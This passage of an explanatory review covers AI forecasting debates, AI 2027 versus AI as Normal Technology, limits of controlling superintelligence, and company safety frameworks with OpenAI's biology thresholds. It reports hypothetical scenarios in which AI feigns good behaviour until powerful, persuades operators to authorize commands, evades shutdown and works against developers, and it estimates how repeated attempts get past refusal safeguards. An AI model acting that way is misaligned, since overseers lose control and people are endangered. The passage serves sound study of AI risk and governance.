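The same panel's experts expected the best horizon on METR's measure, at 80 percent success, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and its superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. This gives little reason to trust the panel's judgment of how fast AI is improving, though it doesn't refute the 2050 estimate, because short software tasks are very different from the full range of office jobs.

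Small changes in wording can move forecast dates by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks. Wording can have an even larger effect on estimates of tiny probabilities. In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 percent when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of rare events, such as lightning strikes, the median was 1 in 15 million.

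A similar dispute arose over the institute's current panel in November 2025. The institute had asked members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress best matched a slow, moderate or rapid scenario, and the average expert's answer for the rapid one was 23 percent. The institute first reported this as a 23 percent probability. Critics pointed out that someone who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23 percent chance that everyone will, and the institute corrected its wording. Critics also complained that even the slow scenario included AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, which might lead people to regard rapid progress as normal. One of the report's authors defended most of the design and said that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

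Surveys can still show which way opinion is moving when the same panel answers the same question over time, even if the wording distorts the answers themselves. But anyone who cites a date such as 2050 should also give the question that respondents were asked.

### What the errors and the trends imply

Todd's review is better evidence that forecasters shared a bias than that AI is unpredictable. Nearly all of them expected too little progress, whereas if they had been guessing, about half should have expected too much. People can correct a consistent error, and Todd says his forecasts improved after he did so at the end of 2025. He also suggests a correction for the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Their forecasts have an advantage because they are partly plans. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)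 announced in September that the company had met its goal, set the previous fall, of building an automated research intern by that month.

The misses on revenue, mathematics and programming are not fully independent, because all three improved quickly as the same models became more capable. They may all reflect a single trend since 2024. Anyone who now adds a fixed amount to every forecast is assuming that this trend will continue.

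Steady trends also have limits as a basis for predicting AI, because their rate can change. METR's horizon kept growing exponentially, but its doubling time changed. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 11-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold if it doubles every four months. The rate may be changing again. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes METR's estimate that AI capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, one year would bring 16 months to three years of progress at the old pace. The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

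A reasonable position between these two is that forecasters can predict the loss of a planned model very well and broad measures of ability fairly well a year ahead, but are much worse at predicting which particular skill will arrive, or when. Crawford's 2021 doubt about prediction therefore still partly holds. But the case for relaxing is weaker, because most of the recent surprises left people less time to prepare than they had expected.

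### From a capability to the harm it causes

Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were often right about its economic effects. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large change in GDP or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. A model can pass a test as soon as it is finished, but companies need years to reorganize their work around it.

The 22 participants in the 2023 study of AI risk distinguished what AI can do from how dangerous it is when they gave progress in mathematics little weight. To forecast harm, they also had to judge whether AI would seek power and whether people would stop it, and a mathematical proof doesn't settle either question. METR (2025) faced the same difficulty with AI that speeds up AI research. People who accept the same measurements disagree about whether the result would transform the economy, so METR worked with the Forecasting Research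 Institute to survey 8 forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters.

Biological weapons are a clearer case. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, who estimated that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had thought AI wouldn't reach one critical threshold until 2030, but it did so in early 2025. A test was enough to prove them wrong about the threshold, but the estimate of harm is much harder to check. If the annual chance of such an epidemic rose fivefold, from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent, the probability of a decade without one would fall only from 97 percent to 86 percent. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore provide very little evidence about whether the estimate was right.

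## AI as Normal Technology and AI 2027

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology," and the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027." Both are long accounts of where AI is heading. METR can check a forecast of AI's time horizons within months, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should leave such estimates out of policy. The AI Futures Project thinks people can foresee the danger well enough to start preparing for it. Crawford doubted in 2021 that people could predict future risks or control them. Narayanan and Kapoor share his doubt about prediction but are confident about control, whereas the AI Futures Project is fairly confident about prediction and very worried about control.

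### The argument against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in the newsletter they now call AI as Normal Technology. A forecaster who wants to convince a skeptic usually counts similar events, called a reference class, as an insurer counts past accidents to estimate a driver's risk. The insurer's estimate varies with the accidents it counts, but perhaps only by 20 percent or so. Extinction caused by AI has no such reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but neither helps much to judge whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

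A forecaster can also derive a probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer larger ones are, so they can estimate how often asteroids bigger than any seen to strike will hit. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an asteroid must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI, because the risk depends on future inventions and on how people govern them.

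That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave answers from 0.25 to 12 percent for extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the superforecasters were close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record, which is normally the reason to trust one over another, is almost no evidence of how well they predict rare events. Suppose that one forecaster always gives the true probability, and that another does too but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and by less than one percentage point. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million questions with a logarithmic score, or about a trillion with a score based on squared errors.

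The calculation is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know that a risk is one in a million. It matters less when the dispute is between estimates of 1 percent and 20 percent, because a forecaster who never went below 20 percent would be noticeable after a few thousand questions. The bigger obstacle in that dispute is the lack of a reference class, since someone who is good at forecasting elections may not be good at forecasting superintelligence.

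Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, for two reasons. The first is that under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who says zero and turns out to be wrong gets an infinite penalty, so an uncertain forecaster will lean toward the upper end of the plausible range. This is less of a bias than it looks, because the best estimate for weighing costs and benefits is the average, which can be well above the most likely figure. Someone who thinks the risk is 90 percent likely to be 0.1 percent and 10 percent likely to be 10 percent should report 1.09 percent. The second reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that people who already worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters. They will have no run of results to correct this bias, as election forecasters who favored incumbents would.

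Their last argument is political. They argue that a government that limits what people may build owes those people a justification they could not reasonably reject, and that an extinction forecast with no method behind it does not meet that standard. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to using ordinary forecasts, such as when AI will affect employment, to make policy.

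### Deciding without a number

A government that declines to estimate the probability of a catastrophe still has to decide whether to restrict AI. Suppose a restriction would cost $100 billion and the catastrophe it guards against would cost $100 trillion. The restriction is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the reduction were smaller than that, even if no official has estimated it.

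Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgment of this kind themselves when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because people who can't estimate a risk can't be sure whether a policy will raise or lower it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

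This objection seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for most risks, because governments can deal with them once evidence arrives. But applied to a danger that might be irreversible, it favors going ahead while the evidence is poor, which is when Collingridge thought a technology was easiest to control.

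### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes reporting ignorance separately instead of hiding it in a single probability. He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. There are at least three reasonable answers to how strongly they should expect to roll a star.

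| Measure | What it expresses | Answer for a star | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | Strength of the evidence for a star | 1/6 | Only one side definitely has a star |
| Probability | How likely a star is | 1/3 | One of the three visible sides has a star |
| Plausibility | What remains after removing the evidence against a star | 4/6 | Only the two blank sides are ruled out |

The probability is the only answer that requires a guess about the hidden sides. An answer of 1/3 assumes they resemble the visible ones. Someone who thought each hidden side was equally likely to be starred or blank would say 5/12.

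For a catastrophe, let *C* be the weight of evidence that it will happen, *N* the weight of evidence that it won't, and *I* the ignorance that remains, so that the three add up to 1. Then

Belief = *C*, Plausibility = *C* + *I*, and probability = *C*/(*C* + *N*).

For the die, *C* is 1/6, *N* is 2/6 and *I* is 3/6. With no ignorance, all three measures are the same number.

A probability of 25 percent, the concerned group's median at the start of the 2023 study, could therefore come from experts with very different amounts of evidence. An expert with *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.75 and no ignorance thinks the evidence is complete and mostly reassuring. Another with *C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.003 and *I* = 0.996 has almost no evidence either way, and considers a catastrophe 99.7 percent plausible. Lohn shows that the concerned and skeptical groups could even have had the same Belief, 0.05 percent, despite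 probabilities that differed 250-fold, if the skeptics had seen much more evidence against a catastrophe. He doubts that the groups shared the same Belief, because they also cited different evidence for their views, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

The method has trouble combining experts' judgments, because the analyst's choices can change the answer tenfold. Suppose that one expert is 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and another, independently, is 20 percent certain. If the rest of each expert's weight represents ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 percent. If the rest represents evidence against a catastrophe, the combined weight is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for safety. The remaining 0.29 is conflict between the experts. One standard rule discards the conflict and rescales the other weights, which gives a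 Belief of 4.2 percent. Another treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3 percent and a Plausibility of 32 percent.

Lohn calls this an important shortcoming. He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts have had less practice with them than with probability. The proposal also doesn't settle what a government should do. If a restriction is worthwhile at any risk above 1 percent, a Belief of 0.1 percent and a Plausibility of 99.7 percent don't determine whether to impose it. But they make it obvious that the expert is mostly reporting ignorance, and that research might be more useful than another survey.

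### The case for treating AI as normal

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal does not mean it will be unimportant. They expect AI to spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

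Much of the argument depends on the delay between inventing a method and changing how people live. Someone has to turn the method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations often have to reorganize around it. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

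Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can cause serious harm. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help detect a case before a doctor does. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers could not safely let them learn by trial and error.

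The argument about control starts by distinguishing an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. This distinction also gave The Ezra Klein Show's interview with Narayanan its title, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). However capable an AI is, its power depends partly on what people connect it to and allow it to do. Narayanan and Kapoor would limit that power with methods engineers already use, such as giving a program access only to what it needs, making its actions reversible, monitoring it, and having it stop automatically when something goes wrong. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of supervision.

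They also expect dangerous systems to fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, people wouldn't give it a more important job. An AI might pretend to behave well until it had enough power to stop, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. They later wrote in AI as Normal Technology that keeping AI under control without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

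Companies have some incentive to be careful. Waymo, which had the strongest safety culture among the self-driving car companies, is now ahead of its rivals, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its license and closed. The incentive works in this case because crashes are visible and people know whom to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it has worked less well for social media, where social harms are hard to trace to a recommendation algorithm. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission because armed forces are among the buyers most likely to accept risks for an advantage.

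### Resilience or restriction

Like Wildavsky, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience. They also want governments to reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who may obtain or build powerful AI. Examples include licenses for developers, export controls on chips and bans on the public release of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). They doubt that such limits would last, because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling.

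Narayanan and Kapoor also think that permitting only a few models would do harm if AI is a normal technology. One flaw would affect every product built on those models, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defenders would lose tools for finding weaknesses in their own systems. A handful of companies would hold more economic and political power, and the harms Narayanan and Kapoor worry about most, such as inequality and mass surveillance, come from people using AI for their own ends. They would rather counter phishing by improving email filters than by trying to stop a model from writing persuasive messages, because a fraudster's request can look the same as a marketer's.

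"AI as Normal Technology" sorts resilience measures by whether they would still help if its view of AI is wrong. Early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government would help either way. Promoting open models and competition would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper recommends promoting them cautiously and being ready to change course.

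Being ready to change course is a weak safeguard here because, unlike a subsidy that a government can repeal, a model can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded it. By Collingridge's standard, releasing one is the kind of decision that calls for the most care. A temporary restriction is easier to reverse, although Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the power it concentrates tends to be permanent too. They have also written that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", which is a reason to value policies that would still work in that case.

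### How AI 2027 gets to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company that focuses on building AI to do AI research. Each model helps develop the next, so progress speeds up. During 2027 the company goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence. Its developers train the models to succeed at tasks and to appear honest, but can't verify what goals the models have acquired. A Chinese rival is only months behind, so every delay looks dangerous.

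Researchers then find evidence that their best model is working against them, and the scenario splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps using the model, which gains the trust of the government and the armed forces, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company shuts the model off and builds a more transparent one that people can control, though a very small group ends up with enormous power. When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that could do virtually everything people do, but their median dates were 2028 and 2031.

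The AI 2027 scenario depends on how much AI progress speeds up further AI research. Suppose every year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles the speed of research. The first such year takes twelve months, the next takes six and the one after that takes three, so any amount of progress would fit into two years. But if AI can do 90 percent of the work instantly and the other 10 percent takes as long as before, perhaps because researchers have to wait for large training runs, research will go at most ten times as fast. AI 2027 assumes AI will also find ways around most of the remaining obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of these obstacles, such as the need to test products with real customers, lie outside the AI and will remain however much it improves its own design.

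The forecasting record of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, partly supports each view. In 2021 he published a forecast of how AI would develop up to 2026. According to AI as Normal Technology, the forecast was "eerily accurate" about the technology, but he has conceded that it was mostly wrong about the effects on society.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, answered the normal-technology essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that hospitals and courts are the wrong places to measure adoption, because the boldest users set the pace. One study found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. These figures are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's, since a doctor can ask a chatbot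 for a second opinion every day without letting it make any decisions.

The scenario in AI 2027 depends mainly on what AI companies, governments and armed forces do, not on wide adoption of AI. An AI company can use a new model as soon as it finishes training it. Slow diffusion would probably keep AI's effects on GDP modest for some years, but progress inside the companies could still be fast.

The AI Futures Project compares self-driving cars, which took two decades to develop, with teenagers, some of whom drive passably after ten or twenty hours. The comparison suggests that the delay came from how slowly the software learned rather than from driving itself. It is a little unfair, because teenagers have already spent years learning to see and move. It also doesn't cover knowledge that requires experiments on people, such as whether a drug is safe over five years. An AI that learned more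 from each patient would need fewer patients, but it would still have to wait five years for the results.

The two sides mean different things by human ability when they argue about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think the best human teams are already close to the limit that chance allows. The AI Futures Project replied that evolution had no reason to give people the best possible forecasting skills, and that each group of record-holders has lost to a better one. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never meant biological limits, because they count the tools people use, including AI, as part of human ability. By that definition, AI can hardly surpass people as long as the people using it stay in charge,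 but the AI Futures Project doubts that they will.

The most important of these disagreements is about control. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and limited access are valuable for AI at about the human level, and in AI 2027's better ending, a mediocre control system provides the time that saves humanity. But the group expects these methods to fail against something much smarter. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency with excellent computer security, which still has to worry that its own staff may be working for the enemy. This is a fair objection to relying on control alone, although it assumes that the AI will become much more capable than the people and other AIs watching it.

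### Risks that might be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions and causes a disaster, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 thought had a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation wouldn't remove much of the uncertainty.

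The AI Futures Project doubts that the distinction holds. It argues that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, and that a secret plan to invade Taiwan would be a hidden fact that research could uncover. It also thinks that setting aside speculative risks leads to disaster. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic, while others pointed out that very bad outcomes are rare and that the extrapolation relied on unproven assumptions. The second way of thinking usually works. The AI Futures Project objects that people who are very uncertain about a danger often act as if they were certain of safety.

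One example can't show how often such warnings come true, and the group itself mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. But the asteroid is an awkward example for Narayanan and Kapoor, because astronomers treated a speculative estimate of 2 percent as a reason to measure the orbit immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to fund research that reduces uncertainty, so the practical disagreement is about what to do during that research.

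"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that there is little point in planning for whatever follows the advanced but controllable AI it describes, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have planned for electricity. The AI Futures Project takes this comparison to suggest a gap of 50 to 100 years, and replies that people now wish earlier generations had acted sooner on climate change and antibiotic resistance. That reply is persuasive for cheap precautions, but less so for measures that depend on knowing how an AI several decades from now will work.

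### A proof that no program can detect all harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues proved that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. Some people think this mathematical result settles whether AI can be controlled.

They did this by reducing the problem to one that Alan Turing had solved in 1936. Turing proved that no procedure can always tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. If someone had such a procedure, a programmer could write a program that applied it to itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted. The argument about harm goes as follows:

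1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm could examine any program and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program *T*, and write a new program *Q* that runs *T* in a sealed simulation, where it can't hurt anyone, and does something harmful if *T* ever stops.
3. *Q* harms people if *T* stops, and otherwise does not.
4. Applying Harm to *Q* would therefore reveal whether *T* stops, which Turing proved no procedure can always do. So Harm can't exist.

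The proof is sound, but it shows little about superintelligence in particular. *Q* needn't be intelligent, and a similar argument applies to almost any question about what programs do, including whether they ever print the number 7. Programmers still know that many particular programs never print it. The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, always gives a result and is never wrong. A checker that sometimes returns "I can't tell" is still possible, and a cautious company could refuse to run any program its checker didn't approve.

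Engineers can also design a program so that they can prove things about it. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Narayanan and Kapoor list this technique, called formal verification, among their methods of control. Engineers don't have to prove anything about an AI itself if a small, verified program controls what it can reach. Such a program could guarantee that no command gets to a power station without a valid signature from a human operator.

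Such a guarantee covers only what someone has specified. For example, the AI could persuade the operator to sign, and the signature would still be valid. Nobody knows how to write "harms people" as a mathematical condition, or how to prove much about a neural network with hundreds of billions of parameters. These are serious practical obstacles to controlling advanced AI, but research might reduce them, and Alfonseca and colleagues' proof doesn't affect them.

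### What the two groups agree on

In July 2025, CSET held a workshop at which members of both groups tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, failed. The two groups then wrote a joint article with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, which Asterisk published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Both sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds "strong AGI". They define this as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, but faster and cheaper. Both also agree that nothing would be normal if companies built and deployed strong AGI within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed if that happened. They don't expect it to, because they think strong AGI could emerge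 only through long experience in the real world.

The two groups give similar advice for the present. Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not let current ones run critical systems on their own. Governments should require AI companies to be open about their safety measures and should have enough expertise to follow what the companies are doing. Both groups think it would be dangerous for a company to achieve rapid AI self-improvement in secret.

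The article doesn't contain an agreed test for deciding between the two views, though its authors said they were still working on one. It does include several relevant expectations.

| Observation | What it would suggest | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong AGI in use within ten years | The normal-technology view has failed | It hasn't happened |
| AI takes over AI research | AI 2027 is more likely to be right | Partial speed-up at one company, by METR's estimate |
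| AI matches experts on most existing benchmarks | Little, since both groups expected it within a few years | Well under way |
| AI still sometimes fails to book a simple flight in 2029 | Little, since both groups thought it possible | Too early to say |
| AI makes discoveries by itself before 2029 | Faster progress than either group expected | It has happened in mathematics |

The last row is the most striking because both groups made the same mistake. They predicted in their joint article that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. Less than a year after they wrote this, OpenAI announced that AI had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematics may be a special case, since a computer can check a proof without an experiment, but the article made no exception for it.

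Unreliability is harder to observe from average scores. Two agents might each succeed at 90 percent of their tasks, but one always fails at the same tenth while the other fails at random. A user can safely leave the first agent to do the remaining tasks but has to watch the second on every task. A paper co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy.

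### The two positions in November 2026

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI went from 2028 to 2030. By April 2026, the group was moving its dates earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes.

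Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change on November 10. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given only a 50 percent chance of one arriving before 2029.

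METR's study of Anthropic was the main reason. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on a combined index of test scores until October 2025, and about 29 a year after that, or 1.9 times as many. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would be speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which Lifland and colleagues calculate is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

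This is the best evidence so far for AI 2027's feedback loop, though it isn't very precise and outsiders can't check much of it. Even if the guess of 80 percent is right, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up gives a range of 1.2 to 2.6 for AI's share in the same calculation. Most of the tests in the index also have clear goals and answers that a computer can check.

The exact year in these forecasts is unreliable, since the group moved its forecast by a year or more in response to a single study. But every date the group has given for these milestones since April 2025 falls within about ten years. For most of those dates, a government that needs five years to prepare would have the same reason to start now.

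On the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization called STABL to study what limits AI's effects on society. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast society is transformed. They want resilience to become central to managing the risks, with alignment as one defense among many. The first item on their research agenda is how to measure progress toward AI that improves itself, which they had hardly discussed in 2025.

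Their early results contrast with METR's. They gave leading AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks, where it has not. Both findings can be true, since AI could greatly speed up the checkable parts of research while people still choose the questions and judge the results.

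The two groups are therefore now watching the same development, which they weren't in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer agents. If reviewers begin accepting the agents' papers, Narayanan and Kapoor will lose one of their main reasons for thinking that self-improvement is far off, and they have acknowledged that self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. If reviewers are still rejecting the papers at the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project will have to explain how AI could replace the best human researchers without being able to write an acceptable paper.

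## Company safety frameworks and the laws built on them

Governments may have to act on AI before people agree about how dangerous it is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on little evidence, may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, AI may improve too fast for them to catch up. The dilemma is much like Collingridge's, but it plays out over months instead of decades.

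Transformer, a publication about AI policy, describes a possible solution proposed in a paper on evidence-based policy. Governments would decide in advance how to respond to particular findings, such as a dangerous ability in a model or a harm that has already happened. Several AI companies had already written such plans for themselves.

### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, explained if-then commitments in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). A company making such a commitment names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going any further. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure users couldn't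 easily get that help. By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks like this, and sixteen companies had said they would.

People can support such a commitment even if they disagree about whether the danger is close. Suppose the tests cost $50 million and, if a model had the dangerous ability, safeguards would cost $1 billion and prevent $5 billion of harm on average. Someone who sees only a 5 percent chance of a model ever having the ability expects a net benefit of 0.05 × $4 billion − $50 million, or $150 million. Someone who puts the chance at 90 percent expects $3.55 billion, so both should favor the commitment.

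But they also have to roughly agree on how much harm a capable model would do. A skeptic who expected only $500 million of harm would reject the safeguards even if the model certainly had the ability. If an evaluator found that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the concerned and skeptical groups in the 2023 study of AI risk would still disagree widely, but the skeptics might then be worried enough to want safeguards.

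The scheme therefore requires people to identify the right hazards, design tests that detect them in time, and have safeguards ready when needed, but not to forecast when AI will become dangerous or estimate the overall probability of a catastrophe.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six AI abilities to prepare for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To get a threshold, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI put nuclear weapons and AI that replicates itself in a second group, without thresholds, for further research.

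Companies still need to do some forecasting because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company tests its models every two months and needs six months to build a safeguard. A model might reach the warning level just after a test, so the safeguard could arrive eight months later. If the measured ability doubles every four months, as METR's time horizons recently have, it will have grown fourfold by then, so the company must set the warning level at a quarter of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles every seven months, the warning level can be about 45 percent of the dangerous level.

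A promise to halt removes this problem, because a company can stop whether or not its safeguards are ready. Without such a promise, the scheme depends on forecasting how fast AI will improve and how long the safeguards will take.

### A biological threshold, from test to safeguard

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give a novice real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. The company first runs a set of tests, each with a cutoff score that suggests the model may have reached this threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, which can ask for deeper investigation or recommend safeguards. Top management makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

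OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results for Astra, released in September 2026. In three of the tests, the warning score is roughly that of an expert at the 80th percentile. In the test of practical knowledge, it is the score that the experts' most common answers receive.

| Test | Warning score | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
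| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous questions, which lowers its scores without making it less knowledgeable. The company therefore counts refusals as correct answers, and in the third test this moves Astra past the warning score. Astra answered 38 of that test's 60 questions correctly and refused about 16. If it had done as well on those 16 as on the other 44, it would have scored 86 percent, so it would pass the warning score even without the generous assumption that it would have got all 16 right.

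Astra exceeded three of the four warning scores, and OpenAI treated it as High. This was a precaution, because a model that can answer questions about laboratory work can't necessarily enable a novice to do it. OpenAI says that studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion, and that two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful.

The High rating requires safeguards before release. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, uses other AI systems to check its answers and block harmful ones, and bans people who misuse it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

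About one dangerous request in six still got through. OpenAI is less worried about single failures because it expects an attacker to need help with many steps. If an attacker needed ten answers and had a 17.1 percent chance of getting each one independently, the chance of getting all ten would be about one in 50 million. With 20 tries at each question, it would rise to about 79 percent. OpenAI's approach therefore relies heavily on noticing people who keep trying.

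The framework sets no numerical standard for these safeguards. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judges whether they do. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened this requirement. The newsletter article *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate", especially for AI that acts against its developers' intentions. It objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

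### When tests can't settle the question

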